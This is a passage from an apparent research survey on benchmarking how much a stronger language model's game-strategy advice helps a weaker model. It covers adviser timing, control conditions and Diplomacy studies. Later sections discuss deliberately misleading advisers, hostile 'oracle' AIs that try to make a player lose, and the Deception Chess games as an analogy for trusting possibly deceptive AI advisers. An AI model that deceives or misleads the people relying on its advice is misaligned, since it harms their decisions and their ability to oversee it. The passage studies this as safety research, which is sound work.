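On the other hand, the evaluator can describe a fixed program exactly. For 20 of the *GENSTRAT* games, language models wrote complete strategies that the game engine then played. Other models faced these programs with or without a description of the strategy in their prompt. The description was worth an average of 0.72 chips per game. In five solved games, the developers could place each player on a scale from the worst possible response (0) to the best (1):

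| Player | Strategy hidden | Strategy described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Values slightly above 1 are sampling error. The two stronger models used the description almost perfectly, while Llama apparently gained nothing from it in these games, although its results are uncertain. The description covered the opponent's strategy but left the model to work out a reply, so it falls short of strategic advice. The results do show that even models that hold their own against perfect play can have room to improve in a game, because exploiting a weak opponent takes more than sound play.

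Language models make less predictable opponents than scripted programs. If advice developed against scripts also works against language models, it probably does more than exploit the scripts' weaknesses. But language models are poor benchmarks. Providers change and retire them, after which nobody can repeat the test. Each game also requires paying for two models, and both have to keep working. Service failures prevented GPT-5.2 from finishing Li and colleagues' small tournament. A language model also may not adapt to its opponent. In *GENSTRAT*, every match is a single deal and the models have no memory of earlier matches, so they have little chance to work out how the other side plays.

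An opponent that adapts can expose a plan that works only until someone counters it. Artiles and colleagues found that handbooks good enough to beat mid-ranked models won almost nothing against Claude Opus 5, which adjusts to its opponent. Cui and colleagues' puzzle procedure works similarly, by following the most damaging reply.

Such opponents make modest gains hard to detect, because a weak player may lose every game with or without advice. They also respond differently to advised and unaided play, so players with and without advice do not face the same opposition. A loss could also mean either that the advice was wrong or that the player failed to adjust it. Fixed opponents of suitable strength are therefore best for the main measurement, and language models and adaptive opponents can serve as harder tests of the same advice.

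### Five candidates compared

In the table, poker means two-player Texas hold'em, and *TextCraft* represents real-time strategy games.

| | Chess | Poker | Diplomacy | *TextCraft* | Generated card games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between adviser and player | Wide | Wide | Hard to isolate among seven players | Very wide | Small in easy games, wide in hard ones |
| Strategy fits into words | Partly, since calculation often decides | Mostly, though exact bluffing rates are hard to follow | Mostly, but negotiation takes judgement | Yes for a set plan, less so for adapting it | Probably, but untested |
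| Reading and legal moves | Good in familiar positions | Easy | Harder, with long messages and many orders | Easy to read, but weak players' orders often fail | Easy |
| Scoring | An engine can rate every move | Chips won | Territory, which depends on alliances | Win, draw or loss | Chips won, with an exact ceiling in small games |
| Risk of memorised play | High | High | Moderate | Low for now | Lowest |
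| Luck | None in the rules | High | No dice, but six unpredictable rivals | Some | High, but deals can be repeated |

Advice in Diplomacy is the closest to what people might want from an AI system, but Diplomacy is the worst game to start with. A player can follow good advice and still lose because two neighbours formed an alliance, so the evaluator would need many long games to average this out. Poker is far more practical, but its strategy is widely published, and Li and colleagues found few strong public programs to use as opponents. The leading model in their test, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached the top of the poker ladder.

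*TextCraft* is a good test of plans that unfold over hundreds of decisions. The risk that models play it from memory is low, but it may rise because Artiles and colleagues have published the full records of all 3,615 games, and future models may train on them. New maps and rules would help limit that risk.

Generated card games meet the most requirements for a first benchmark, especially games small enough to solve but still difficult for the chosen player. The evaluator can replace them whenever models might have seen them. Their main weakness is that all 50 come from one family of betting games. To test how far the results carry over, the developers built six different games with the same engine, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Ten models ranked in almost the same order on these as on the card games (correlation 0.95). This test measured only how well models play, and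 nobody has yet tested whether a good adviser in one of these games is also a good adviser in the others.

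## Choosing the adviser, the player and the form of advice

Once the evaluator has a game, they still have to decide what the adviser sees, when it gives advice, how much it may give and whether the player can ask it questions. Changing any of these can change which ability the benchmark measures, even if the game and the two models stay the same.

### What the adviser sees

An adviser that sees only the rules has to work out a strategy itself, so a gain shows that it can get from rules to a plan and explain it. This test is demanding, and the gain may well be zero, as it was for the *TextCraft* player that won no games with a rules-only handbook. If the adviser also receives engine analysis, as in Cui and colleagues' chess puzzles, the benchmark mostly measures how well the adviser translates that analysis for the player. If the adviser sees the current position, it can simply name the move,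 and the player is again delegating the decision.

Records of the player's past games let the adviser address the mistakes that this player actually makes, so any gain reflects how well the adviser diagnoses those mistakes as well as its grasp of strategy. Artiles and colleagues' more successful handbooks came from such records. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) goes further and trains an adviser on a player's failures. The adviser then writes separate advice for each task, and the same text can go to a different player. On a set of finance tasks, the advised player cost 23% more per query than the unaided one because it had to read the advice and do the extra work. It still cost 37% less than the same player at a high reasoning setting, and it scored higher. A game benchmark could make the same comparison, since advice is worth little if the player could gain as much by thinking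 for longer.

For a first benchmark, giving every adviser the rules and the same set of practice games seems a reasonable compromise. The adviser gets some evidence about what works without seeing any test positions.

### Four questions about teaching a weaker model

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) is an early controlled study of this kind, using questions instead of games. The player normally wrote its own explanation and then answered. When the adviser intervened, its explanation replaced the player's and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. A budget limited the share of questions the adviser could explain.

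The researchers read up to 100 explanations to confirm that none stated the answer. In mathematics, they gave the player only the first step, because the full working ends in the answer.

On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a small model scored 58% with its own explanations and 63% with those of a larger model from the same family. Explanations written by people helped more. When the size gap between adviser and player was much larger (65 billion parameters against 7 billion), the gain was about 8 points. When the smaller model explained randomly chosen questions to the larger one, the larger model's accuracy fell steadily as more questions were explained.

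**When should the adviser intervene?** The adviser saw a few examples of the player's answers, with and without help. It then put itself in the player's place and estimated how confident the player would be in the correct answer to each new question:

expected benefit = estimated confidence with the adviser's explanation − estimated confidence with the player's own explanation

The adviser explained the questions with the highest expected benefit first. Accuracy peaked at 71% when it explained 40% of the questions, then fell back to 63% when it explained all of them, because some of its explanations were bad. Using the player's true confidence instead of estimates of it raised the peak to 81%.

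These figures overstate the adviser's benefit because the calculation used the answer key, which let the adviser explain only where its explanation would lead the player to the right answer. When the adviser had to rely on its own answers, the improvement at a 20% budget shrank from as much as 7 points to about 2. A game benchmark would have the same problem if an engine decided when the adviser should give advice.

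To personalise the explanations, the researchers showed the adviser human explanations that had corrected this particular player's mistakes. The peak rose only from 71% to 72.6%. With the larger pair of models, the improvement was 2.4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.09).

**Does the benefit carry over to questions that the adviser has not explained?** This is the closest of the four to strategic advice. Over five rounds, the adviser explained ten questions. The explained examples stayed in the player's prompt while it answered other questions unaided. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%, but solved examples without explanations raised it to 59%, so the explanations added only 2.6 points. If a handbook contains sample games, the evaluator should also test the player with the sample games alone.

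Saha and colleagues also found that deliberately misleading advisers could seriously harm the player's performance. Their models are all obsolete, so the effects may differ in size with current ones. Later researchers turned to tasks with many steps, where one piece of advice can change everything that follows. They also began to train advisers, or the programs that decide when to consult them, on the results of earlier advice, which largely replaced asking the adviser to predict how the player would react.

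### When the adviser speaks

The cleanest test of strategic advice is to let the adviser speak only before the game, so that the player has to recognise which part of the advice applies to each position. An adviser that speaks before every move can react to events, but the evaluator then has to stop it from choosing the moves.

In *AdviSD* (2026), a trained adviser can give advice before each of the player's responses or reply that it has none. Each piece of advice applies only to the next response and does not remain in the player's conversation. Such a design also measures whether the adviser can tell when not to give advice.

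Advice on request depends on the player noticing that it needs help, and language models are often bad at this. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let players pause and ask for guidance, but leading models rarely did.

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of advice matters. The player was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the adviser was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. The adviser could contribute before the player's next step, when progress stalled, and just before the player submitted its work. The adviser read the task and everything the player had done so far, but it could not use tools, act or submit an answer. The player could follow, adapt or ignore the advice.

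A separate program decided whether to consult the adviser at each contact point, up to four times per task. It distinguished 24 situations, based on how far the task had progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the player had already received advice. From roughly 150 practice runs for each type of task, it learned whether consulting or staying silent led to better results in each situation. It scored a run as follows:

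value = 1 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0, minus a price for each consultation

For the software tasks, the price of a consultation was about 0.03, so consulting was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

| Tasks completed | Software repair | Command-line work | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Coordinating model decides when to consult | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
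| Random timing | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Every contact point, up to four | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Learned timing | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Adviser alone | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

Learned timing of consultations closed 68%, 44% and 81% of the gap between player and adviser, at less than half the cost of having the adviser do the work. In software repair, it beat random timing by 20 points with a similar number of consultations (2.8 per task against 2.5). The advantage was only 4 points in command-line work, where the tasks have less in common. Each test set had 40 or 50 tasks, which Sowietzki and colleagues ran three times, so small differences mean little.

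In the second row of the table, the language model coordinating the player's work could call the adviser at any time. It did so about once every two tasks, usually in the final third of the task. A benchmark that relied on such requests would give a good adviser little opportunity to improve the player's results.

In 58% of the software failures that remained under learned timing, the main fault was that the player ignored its input. Human reviewers confirmed that relevant advice had reached the player in such cases. *AdviSD* allows for this in its instructions for reviewing the adviser, which include a warning that ignored advice is not automatically wrong.

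Waiting to give advice until the player is stuck is a compromise that suits games badly. Playing a losing card is legal, so it produces no error message like the one from a failed program. The evaluator would need an engine to detect the trouble, and the player could infer from the interruption that the position was critical.

### Consultation in a commercial product

Anthropic's advisor tool is a deployed version of consultation on request. According to its developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the player decides when to call the adviser but cannot attach a question. The adviser receives the full transcript, including the player's instructions and the results of the player's actions, and returns a plan or a correction. It has no tools of its own.

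At the tool's launch in April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its adviser. With the same adviser, Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 points on a software benchmark. The Sonnet comparison isolates the adviser's effect less well, because the unaided model used extended thinking, while the advised one did not and was given a recommended prompt. Anthropic advises developers to test the player alone, the player with the adviser, and the adviser alone, the same three scores an advice benchmark needs.

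Small changes to the timing of advice affect the results. When Haiku 4.5 had not consulted the adviser by its second turn, a short reminder raised its success rate by about 7 points. The same reminder made no measurable difference to Sonnet's success rate and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the player would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the adviser had too little information. A benchmark with advice on request should therefore use the same wording for every player and report how often each one requests advice.

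The tool would be awkward to use directly in a benchmark. When the newest Opus model is the adviser, Anthropic encrypts the advice, so the developer can't read it and an evaluator could not check it for leakage. The evaluator can avoid this by calling the adviser separately and copying its text into the player's prompt.

### How much the adviser may say

If the advice had no length limit, an adviser in a small card game could write out the correct action for every situation. The player would only have to look up its move, so the benchmark would measure careful reading. The forum proposal's limit of 100 bits would prevent this but is probably too severe. Testing several limits, such as 50, 200 and 800 words, would show how the player's gain grows with the length of the advice. If the player gets most of the gain from 50 words, the adviser has picked out the important ideas.

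A length limit on advice should apply to the text the player receives. The limit in Anthropic's tool also counts the adviser's private reasoning, so a tight limit could make the adviser think less as well as write less. The tool's advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

When the adviser speaks during play, the number of interventions needs a limit too. Sowietzki and colleagues found that raising the maximum from four to ten lifted the "every contact point" condition in software repair from 34.0% to about 54.7%, which was higher than the result for learned timing. In customer service, the extra advice lowered the success rate. Advisers therefore can't be compared fairly unless they have the same limit.

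### Whether the player can ask questions

Letting the player ask the adviser questions makes the test more like real consultation, but it also tests whether the player can identify what it does not understand. A player that asks nothing may score badly even with an excellent adviser, and one that asks "What should I play here?" is delegating the move rather than seeking strategic advice.

Letting the player ask the adviser questions makes sense as a separate condition, outside the main test. The player could read the handbook and then ask, say, three questions before seeing any test position. The difference between its scores with and without questions would measure what the conversation added.

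In an alternative used by Asawa and colleagues, the player makes a first attempt, the adviser comments on it without being asked, and the player revises its answer. They found that this worked better on complex tasks, partly because the adviser only had to check an attempt instead of solving the problem from scratch. In a game, the player could propose a plan before play begins and the adviser could criticise it. The benchmark would then measure the adviser's ability to find faults more than its ability to devise a strategy.

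### The better player may not be the better adviser

According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, accepts only advisers that rank at or above the main model in capability. Building this rule into a benchmark would be a mistake, though it is sensible for a product.

Asawa and colleagues trained small models to advise larger ones. For each task, the small model wrote several pieces of advice, the larger model tried to follow each, and training reinforced the advice that led to better results. On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained adviser raised the score of GPT-5.2, which was not used in the training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 tax problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

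In the clearest mismatch in size, a model with 3 billion parameters advised one with 7 billion on translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The advice raised the larger model's score from 31.2 to 39.0 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the reference translation. Training the larger model directly raised the score to 42.4.

These results show that a smaller model can give useful advice, but not quite that a worse-performing one can. Asawa and colleagues compared the advised player with the player alone, but not with the trained adviser alone. The 3-billion-parameter adviser might have translated Kalamang better than the untrained player it advised. An evaluator has to measure how well each model performs the task alone before calling either one stronger.

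Sometimes the adviser knows something the player doesn't. In another experiment, the adviser learned from feedback how long each of five users liked their reviews to be, which the player had not been told. With its advice, the player wrote reviews close to the preferred lengths, scoring 0.94 out of 1. An adviser that has watched the test opponent play has a similar advantage, so its advice may help even if it understands the game no better than the player does. Advice may add nothing when the adviser has neither kind of advantage. For example, a trained adviser brought no significant improvement on standard mathematics problems that its player already handled well.

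Training an adviser on the player's results can make its advice too specific for a benchmark of strategic advice. One adviser responded to a software fault with a general four-step plan before training, but afterwards told the player to run one particular search command. Naming the next action is an effective way to help, so an adviser trained like this for a game would probably learn to give moves away unless the evaluator penalised it.

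### Simulated weak players

If the player stands in for a person, an ordinary weak model may make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Asking a strong model to imitate a beginner does not solve the problem. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated chess players for fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how often the simulator chooses the move that a particular person played. Responsiveness is how often it switches from that person's mistake to the engine's best move after reading a tutor's guidance.

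| Simulated player | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to imitate the person | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, which predicts human moves but cannot read advice | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| *StudentSim* | 0.51 | 0.91 |

To build their simulators, Yang and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 records from 100 people on Lichess. They then made 30 copies and trained each on 1,000 records from one person. Some records contained only a position and the person's move. Others added guidance written by a language model, followed by the engine's best move as the correct response.

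The people in the chess records never saw this guidance. High responsiveness therefore means that the simulator follows the tutor's guidance, which real people often fail to do. Much of this responsiveness came from the training. In one comparison, it was 0.17 without guidance records and 0.83 when they made up just 2.5% of the training mix. A benchmark that used such a simulator could easily overestimate how much advice would help people. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that only studies with real students can show how individuals respond.

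They wrote the guidance in four styles and illustrate them with one endgame, in which Black turned a winning position into a losing one by pushing a pawn. The right move was king to f7.

- *Error remediation* explains why the pawn move fails and tells the player to move the king to f7.
- *Comparative* guidance works through three candidate moves and concludes that the king move to f7 is best.
- *Strategic* guidance explains that Black must stop White's advanced pawn before pushing its own, and suggests moves "like Kf7".
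- *Socratic* guidance asks five questions, including what role Black's king could play, and never names the move.

| Responsiveness by style | GPT-5.4 | *StudentSim* |
|---|---|---|
| Error remediation | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Comparative | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Strategic | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Socratic | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Scores fall as the guidance leaves more for the player to work out. A player can follow error remediation by copying the move it names, so its higher scores don't show that it is the best way to teach. Even the strategic example names the answer. An advice benchmark should fix the style in advance and remove named moves, or at least report each style separately.

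Yang and colleagues also used a simulator, *StudentSim*, to train a chess tutor. Competitive players found no misleading factual error in 90.5% of its responses, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They rated its teaching quality 3.31 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.99 before the training and 3.08 for the GPT-5.4 version. But the training with *StudentSim* also penalised misdescribing the board and rewarded the intended teaching style, which the training with GPT-5.4 did not, and these additions may explain much of the improvement. The raters judged only the text, so it is unknown whether the tutor makes people play better.

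Simulated people are therefore most useful as an extra set of players. Ordinary weak models are easier to interpret in the main test because their mistakes without advice and their responses to it are their own rather than imitations of a person's.

### Testing several advisers with several players

With one adviser and one player, a large gain could mean that the adviser is good or that the player is unusually receptive. Testing every adviser with every player helps separate these explanations. In this invented example, three advisers each write a handbook for the same card game, and three players use each handbook in turn. The entries are gains in win rate, in percentage points.

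| Adviser (its own win rate) | Player X (30% unaided) | Player Y (35% unaided) | Player Z (50% unaided) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90%) | +4 | +20 | +12 | +12 |
| B (88%) | +1 | +9 | +5 | +5 |
| C (70%) | +10 | +22 | +1 | +11 |
| Average gain | +5 | +17 | +6 | +9.3 |

Player Y gains the most from every adviser, so it is the most receptive. Adviser B plays almost as well as A, but its advice helps less than half as much. If one evaluator had tested only B with Y (+9) and another only A with X (+4), they would have concluded that B was the better adviser. The full grid shows that A's advice helps every player more than B's does.

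Adviser C is a much weaker player than A, yet it helps X and Y more. Its advice does almost nothing for Z, perhaps because Z already knows most of it. A simple calculation shows how unusual this is. If advisers and players contributed independently, the gain for each pair would be:

expected gain = adviser's average + player's average − overall average

For C and Z, that is 11 + 6 − 9.3, or about 8 points, but the actual gain is 1. With enough games to rule out chance, a difference this large would mean that the quality of the advice depends on who receives it. Asawa and colleagues saw some of this in practice. Their advisers also helped models from other developers, but gave the largest gains to the model they had trained with.

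A useful grid might have four advisers and four players from different developers, with some models in both roles. Each player should also be tested with a handbook it wrote itself. If that handbook helps as much as a stronger model's, the gain probably comes from having a written plan rather than from the stronger model's knowledge. At least some players should be open-weight models, which the evaluator can keep and run again years later.

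Each adviser should write several handbooks, because any single one might be unusually good or bad. If each adviser writes five handbooks and each player plays 40 games with each handbook, every adviser-player pair accounts for 200 games. Four advisers and four players make 16 pairs, or 3,200 games. The players need another 800 games without advice, and the advisers need games of their own unless they are already among the players. This is affordable if the card games are short and the players are cheap to run, because the expensive models only have to write 20 handbooks and play enough games to establish their own scores.

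## Control conditions: no advice, empty advice and bad advice

A player may win more games after reading a handbook because of the advice in it or because of the handbook's side effects. The handbook makes the prompt longer, gives the player more to think about before each move, and suggests that an expert has a plan. Any of these can raise or lower the score, even if the advice is worthless. A before-and-after comparison measures the advice and the side effects together, so the evaluator also needs control conditions that keep the side effects but remove the adviser's knowledge.

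In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, got 37% of its judgements right with no explanation, 40% with a placebo explanation and 43% with a real one. About half of the apparent gain therefore did not depend on useful content. The full gain could have been due to chance, however, and DeepSeek-R1, the other model in the experiment, did slightly worse with either kind of explanation than with none.

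### Six controls and what they rule out

In the basic control, the weaker system gets no advice and everything else stays the same, including the rules, the wording of the instructions, the opponent and, in a card game, the deals. Comparing scores with and without advice shows whether the advice and the side effects of giving it together changed the score.

Unrelated text of the same length as the advice shows what a longer prompt does by itself. Even bland text can have an effect. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a simulated financial agent received a notice at every step saying that the simulation was for research. The notice contained no instructions, yet it slightly changed how closely the agent kept to its original ones (p = 0.041, with five runs per condition). In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), nine model configurations attempted 56 data-science tasks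 with instructions written by a language model. The instructions did not significantly improve results, and control text of the same length did about as well.

The choice of filler matters too. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model that read a long set of candidate solutions before answering did worse than one that solved the problem afresh. Solutions to unrelated problems caused much of the same drop in performance. More than half of the wrong answers in that condition (104 of 192) matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems, so the model may well have been copying. Filler for a game should therefore contain nothing that looks like a move. Using several versions is safer, in case one has an odd effect. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used a deliberately wordy control prompt and five paraphrases of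 it.

A player with a handbook may write out more reasoning before each move, and the extra reasoning, rather than the advice itself, might improve its play. To control for this extra computation, the evaluator can count the tokens the advised player produces and get the unaided player to use about as many, by raising its reasoning setting or asking it to reconsider each move. Self-reflection served roughly this purpose in Cui and colleagues' chess study.

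Advice that the player writes for itself tests whether any written plan would help as much as the adviser's. The player should see the same rules and practice games as the adviser and write its handbook in one session. A fresh copy of the player should then use the handbook, so that it doesn't also have the reasoning behind it. *SkillsBench* (2026) used this arrangement for practical computer tasks. In all three set-ups, agents with self-written instructions did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than agents with none, while curated instructions added 18 to 25 points. If self-written advice also lowered scores in a game, the adviser's handbook could beat it without helping the player, so the adviser's handbook would have to beat the unaided score as well.

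Advice written for another game keeps the adviser's confident tone and general tips, such as planning ahead and watching the opponent, but lacks the relevant content. With generated card games, this control takes almost no extra work because the handbook for one game can serve as the control for the next. *SkillCenter* (2026) ran a similar test with four language models. Each received either three instruction texts that a keyword search had picked from a large library or three irrelevant texts of the same length. The retrieved texts never beat the irrelevant ones. The one text that a task required made a decisive difference, but only to models that lacked the knowledge in it. So a handbook that does no better than an irrelevant one may still be good if the player already had the knowledge it contains.

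*TextCraft*'s rules-only handbook is similar to this control, because Artiles and colleagues kept the adviser and length limit the same and removed only the experience of the game.

The final control gives the player the adviser's moves without explanation, to measure what the explanation adds. The player receives sample games, or a list of positions with the right move in each, and has to work out the principles itself. In the chess study, this control was the engine's raw tree.

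### Reading the scores together

The results below are invented, for one weak player of a generated card game. In this example, the evaluator ran enough games for differences of 3 points or more to be real.

| Condition | Win rate | Lead of the adviser's handbook |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 30% | 22 points |
| Unrelated text of equal length | 27% | 25 points |
| Equal extra computation | 34% | 18 points |
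| Player's own handbook | 37% | 15 points |
| Adviser's handbook for another game | 28% | 24 points |
| Adviser's moves without explanation | 41% | 11 points |
| Adviser's handbook | 52% | – |

The weaker system scores 52 with the handbook and 30 without it, a gain of 22 points. Unrelated text lowers the unaided score by 3 points, so the long prompt hurts slightly and the handbook's content is worth about 25 points. Extra thinking raises the unaided score by 4 points, which leaves 18 points of the gain that thinking alone doesn't account for.

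The player's own handbook adds 7 points, so having a plan evidently helps this player even when it wrote the plan itself. The stronger model's plan adds another 15. The player does about as well with a handbook for another game as with unrelated text, so the adviser's tone and general exhortations have no measurable effect.

The adviser's moves alone add 11 points, half of what the full handbook adds. An evaluator would need this row more than any other to claim that the adviser *explained* its strategy well.

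These effects overlap. For instance, writing a handbook is a form of extra thinking. The effects therefore do not add up to a total, so it is better to report the plain advice gain beside the relevant comparisons than to subtract several controls from it at once.

### Advice to people playing Diplomacy

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, a Diplomacy study by Feng Gu and colleagues, used random assignment to separate the effect of advice from everything else that happens in a game. The adviser was built on CICERO, an AI that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary language. The software showed CICERO's moves and messages to a person as suggestions instead of submitting them directly, and recalculated them whenever that person sent a message.

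Forty-one people, some of whom had never played before, took part in twelve games over 117 hours of play. On each turn, the software randomly gave each player no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both. If players had chosen when to get advice, they might have asked mostly when they were in trouble, which would have made the advice look harmful.

The 1,070 player turns went into a linear regression, a formula that predicts an outcome by adding up the contributions of several factors. The outcome was the number of supply centres (the territories that count as points) that a player gained or lost in the turn:

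predicted change = constant + country + turns elapsed + novice or veteran + advice setting

The regression needs a term for each country because some are harder to play. The coefficient for having no advice was about −0.05, so a player without advice could expect to end up one centre worse off after 20 turns, other things being equal. Receiving both kinds of advice had the largest positive coefficient. Gu and colleagues regularised the regression, pulling the coefficients towards zero so that they don't fit noise, so the coefficients show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. The design may also understate the benefit, because a novice who reads a good suggestion on one turn may play better on the next, which might count as a turn without advice.

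With advice, novices performed as well as veterans. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated early, compared with the usual three or four. This is weaker evidence than the regression because the advice setting changed from turn to turn, so there was no group of novices who played whole games without advice.

Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves, and veterans only 6.4%. For messages, the figures were 6.3% and 3.4%. Because a player can reject a set of moves and still use part of it, Gu and colleagues also compared the orders themselves. Agreement is the share of a player's orders that also appear among the suggestions:

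agreement = number of orders in both sets / number of orders the player gives

Equivalence is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. If four of a player's five orders match the suggestions, agreement is 0.8 and equivalence is 0.

At the start of a turn, novices' plans already agreed with the suggestions by 80% on average, and 46% of the sets were identical. By the end of the turn, agreement had fallen by 10% and the share of identical sets by 8%. An evaluator who looked only at the final orders might have concluded from the high overlap that novices were following the advice, when they had moved away from it.

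The paper concludes that reading advice can help even players who don't follow it. This is plausible, since a suggested attack may alert a player to a weakness that they then address another way. But the regression groups turns by the advice offered, whether or not the player took it, so the accepted suggestions could account for the whole benefit. A fifth setting with irrelevant suggestions would have shown whether receiving advice makes a difference regardless of its content.

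Random assignment and the agreement measure also work for AI players. The comparison can be cleaner, because the evaluator can restore a position and have the same model play it with and without advice, with no memory of the other attempt. Acceptance rates measured in people do not apply to models, because people can be proud, tired or suspicious of a machine, while a language model's response depends heavily on what the prompt tells it to do with the advice. In software repair, one model often ignored relevant advice, while o3 followed chess advice that made it play worse.

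### Bad advice as a test of obedience

A good handbook will help a player that does whatever it recommends, and it will also help a player that understands the advice and checks it against the position. Both will gain a lot, so the evaluator can tell them apart by giving both a handbook that is wrong.

In the generated card game where a king counts for no more than a ten, a bad handbook might recommend betting heavily on kings. The bad handbook should match the good one in length, tone and format, and following it should worsen the player's results. The player has the rules in its prompt, so it has the information to spot the mistake. The prompt should say that the advice may or may not be sound. If the prompt describes the advice as expert and tells the player to follow it, a player that does so may only be complying with the prompt. Following bad advice can do a lot of harm. In 2023, Saha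 and colleagues found that deliberately misleading teachers could reduce a student model's accuracy to random chance.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more elaborate version. An oracle here is an AI that can affect the world only by exchanging messages. Before a game of chess, the player would be randomly assigned either a friendly oracle that wants it to win or a hostile one that wants it to lose. Both oracles would be far better at chess than the player, who would know the odds of getting each but not which one it had. The hostile oracle would be likely enough that ignoring every message would beat obeying every message. The experiment would test whether the player could do better than either policy.

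The paper reports no experiments, but several of its design ideas would be useful in an advice benchmark. The player and its opponent should be equally strong when neither has an oracle, so any benefit from the advice is easy to see. The player should also choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle proposes. Every switch is then a case of influence, and a player that would have agreed with the adviser anyway is not counted as influenced. If the advice is a handbook, it is in the prompt from the start, so the evaluator would need a second copy of the player, without the handbook, to choose moves in the same positions.

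Miller and colleagues also point out that blind obedience can be rational. Suppose a prize is behind one of N doors and only the oracle knows which. A player who guesses wins with probability 1/N. A player who obeys wins whenever the oracle is friendly, so obeying is better if

probability that the oracle is friendly > 1/N

With ten doors, it makes sense to obey an oracle that is 85% likely to be hostile. Similarly, a chess player in a hopeless position has almost nothing to lose by following advice that may be bad. A test of obedience should therefore use positions where the player has a fair chance without advice, or a game scored in points, where a bad decision can nearly always make the result worse.

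Convincing bad advice is hard to write. A hostile oracle that suggests obvious blunders reveals that it is hostile, and one that suggests strong moves to gain trust may help the player win. A weak player may also distrust a friendly oracle, because the best move may look strange to them.

### The Deception Chess games

People tried something similar in late 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) described a game in which a weak player had three stronger human advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The game was an analogy for people having to take advice on AI safety from AI systems whose reasoning they can't fully check.

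In the first game, Alex played against Komodo 12, a chess program. Zane put Alex's rating very roughly at 800 to 900, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600 and Komodo's at 1200 to 1300. Zane was the honest adviser, and two forum members, Aphyer and Adam Yedidia, were the liars. All four discussed the moves in a shared chat for about two and a half hours.

Alex won, but was 70% confident that Aphyer, the dishonest adviser, was the honest one. Aphyer had planned to win Alex's trust with good advice and then betray him, but Komodo played so badly that the chance never came. When Zane honestly recommended a queen move, Aphyer made up an objection that the queen might get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the objection was correct, so Aphyer had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to recognise a good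 move than to think of one. But Alex also rejected a sound simplifying move from Zane because it looked suspicious.

Max, who was new to chess, lost the second game. He played the weaker Komodo 10 with three advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He misread the notation more than once and played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. Short of time, he took a rook on the advice of Blake, one of the liars, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. That move lost him his queen and the game. Afterwards, Max said he was sure Blake had been lying.

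Alex trusted the wrong adviser and won, while Max identified a liar and lost after taking his advice. A benchmark that scored players only on whom they trusted would have wrongly ranked Max above Alex. The second game also showed a problem specific to strategic advice. Max could not follow lines more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had to argue in general terms, which made it harder for the honest one to justify his suggestions.

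In the write-up of the second game, Zane listed the time limit and the confusion about notation as confounders, outside factors that distort a result. One commenter objected that people facing the real problem will also be rushed and confused, and that preventing elementary errors is part of an adviser's job. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, and that nobody would assign the problem of AI safety to someone who had never written a line of code. The first commenter answered that today's experts may know just as little about what matters for controlling superintelligence. The commenter added that an honest adviser could have stopped to teach the notation, and that if fear of liars prevented this, that would be worth knowing.

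Zane conceded that the time limit was part of the design, though a longer game would model the real problem more closely. Zane also agreed that the confusion about notation did not model it well. Another commenter wanted several games of 20 to 30 minutes instead of one long one, and was told that advisers need time to explain and players need time to weigh the advice.

Testing the same beginner with three honest advisers and the same time limit could settle much of this dispute. If Max lost those games too, deception was not the main problem. The first game also lacks a control, so nobody knows how often Alex alone would have beaten Komodo. Zane organised only two games, which is understandable because each one required coordinating five participants for most of an evening. AI players and advisers could repeat the experiment hundreds of times, with all the controls.

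### Reporting the gain and the loss together

An evaluator who has run both good and bad advice should publish two numbers for each player:

gain from good advice = score with good advice − unaided score

loss from bad advice = unaided score − score with bad advice

In this invented example, three players each win half their games unaided.

| Player | Good advice | Bad advice | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
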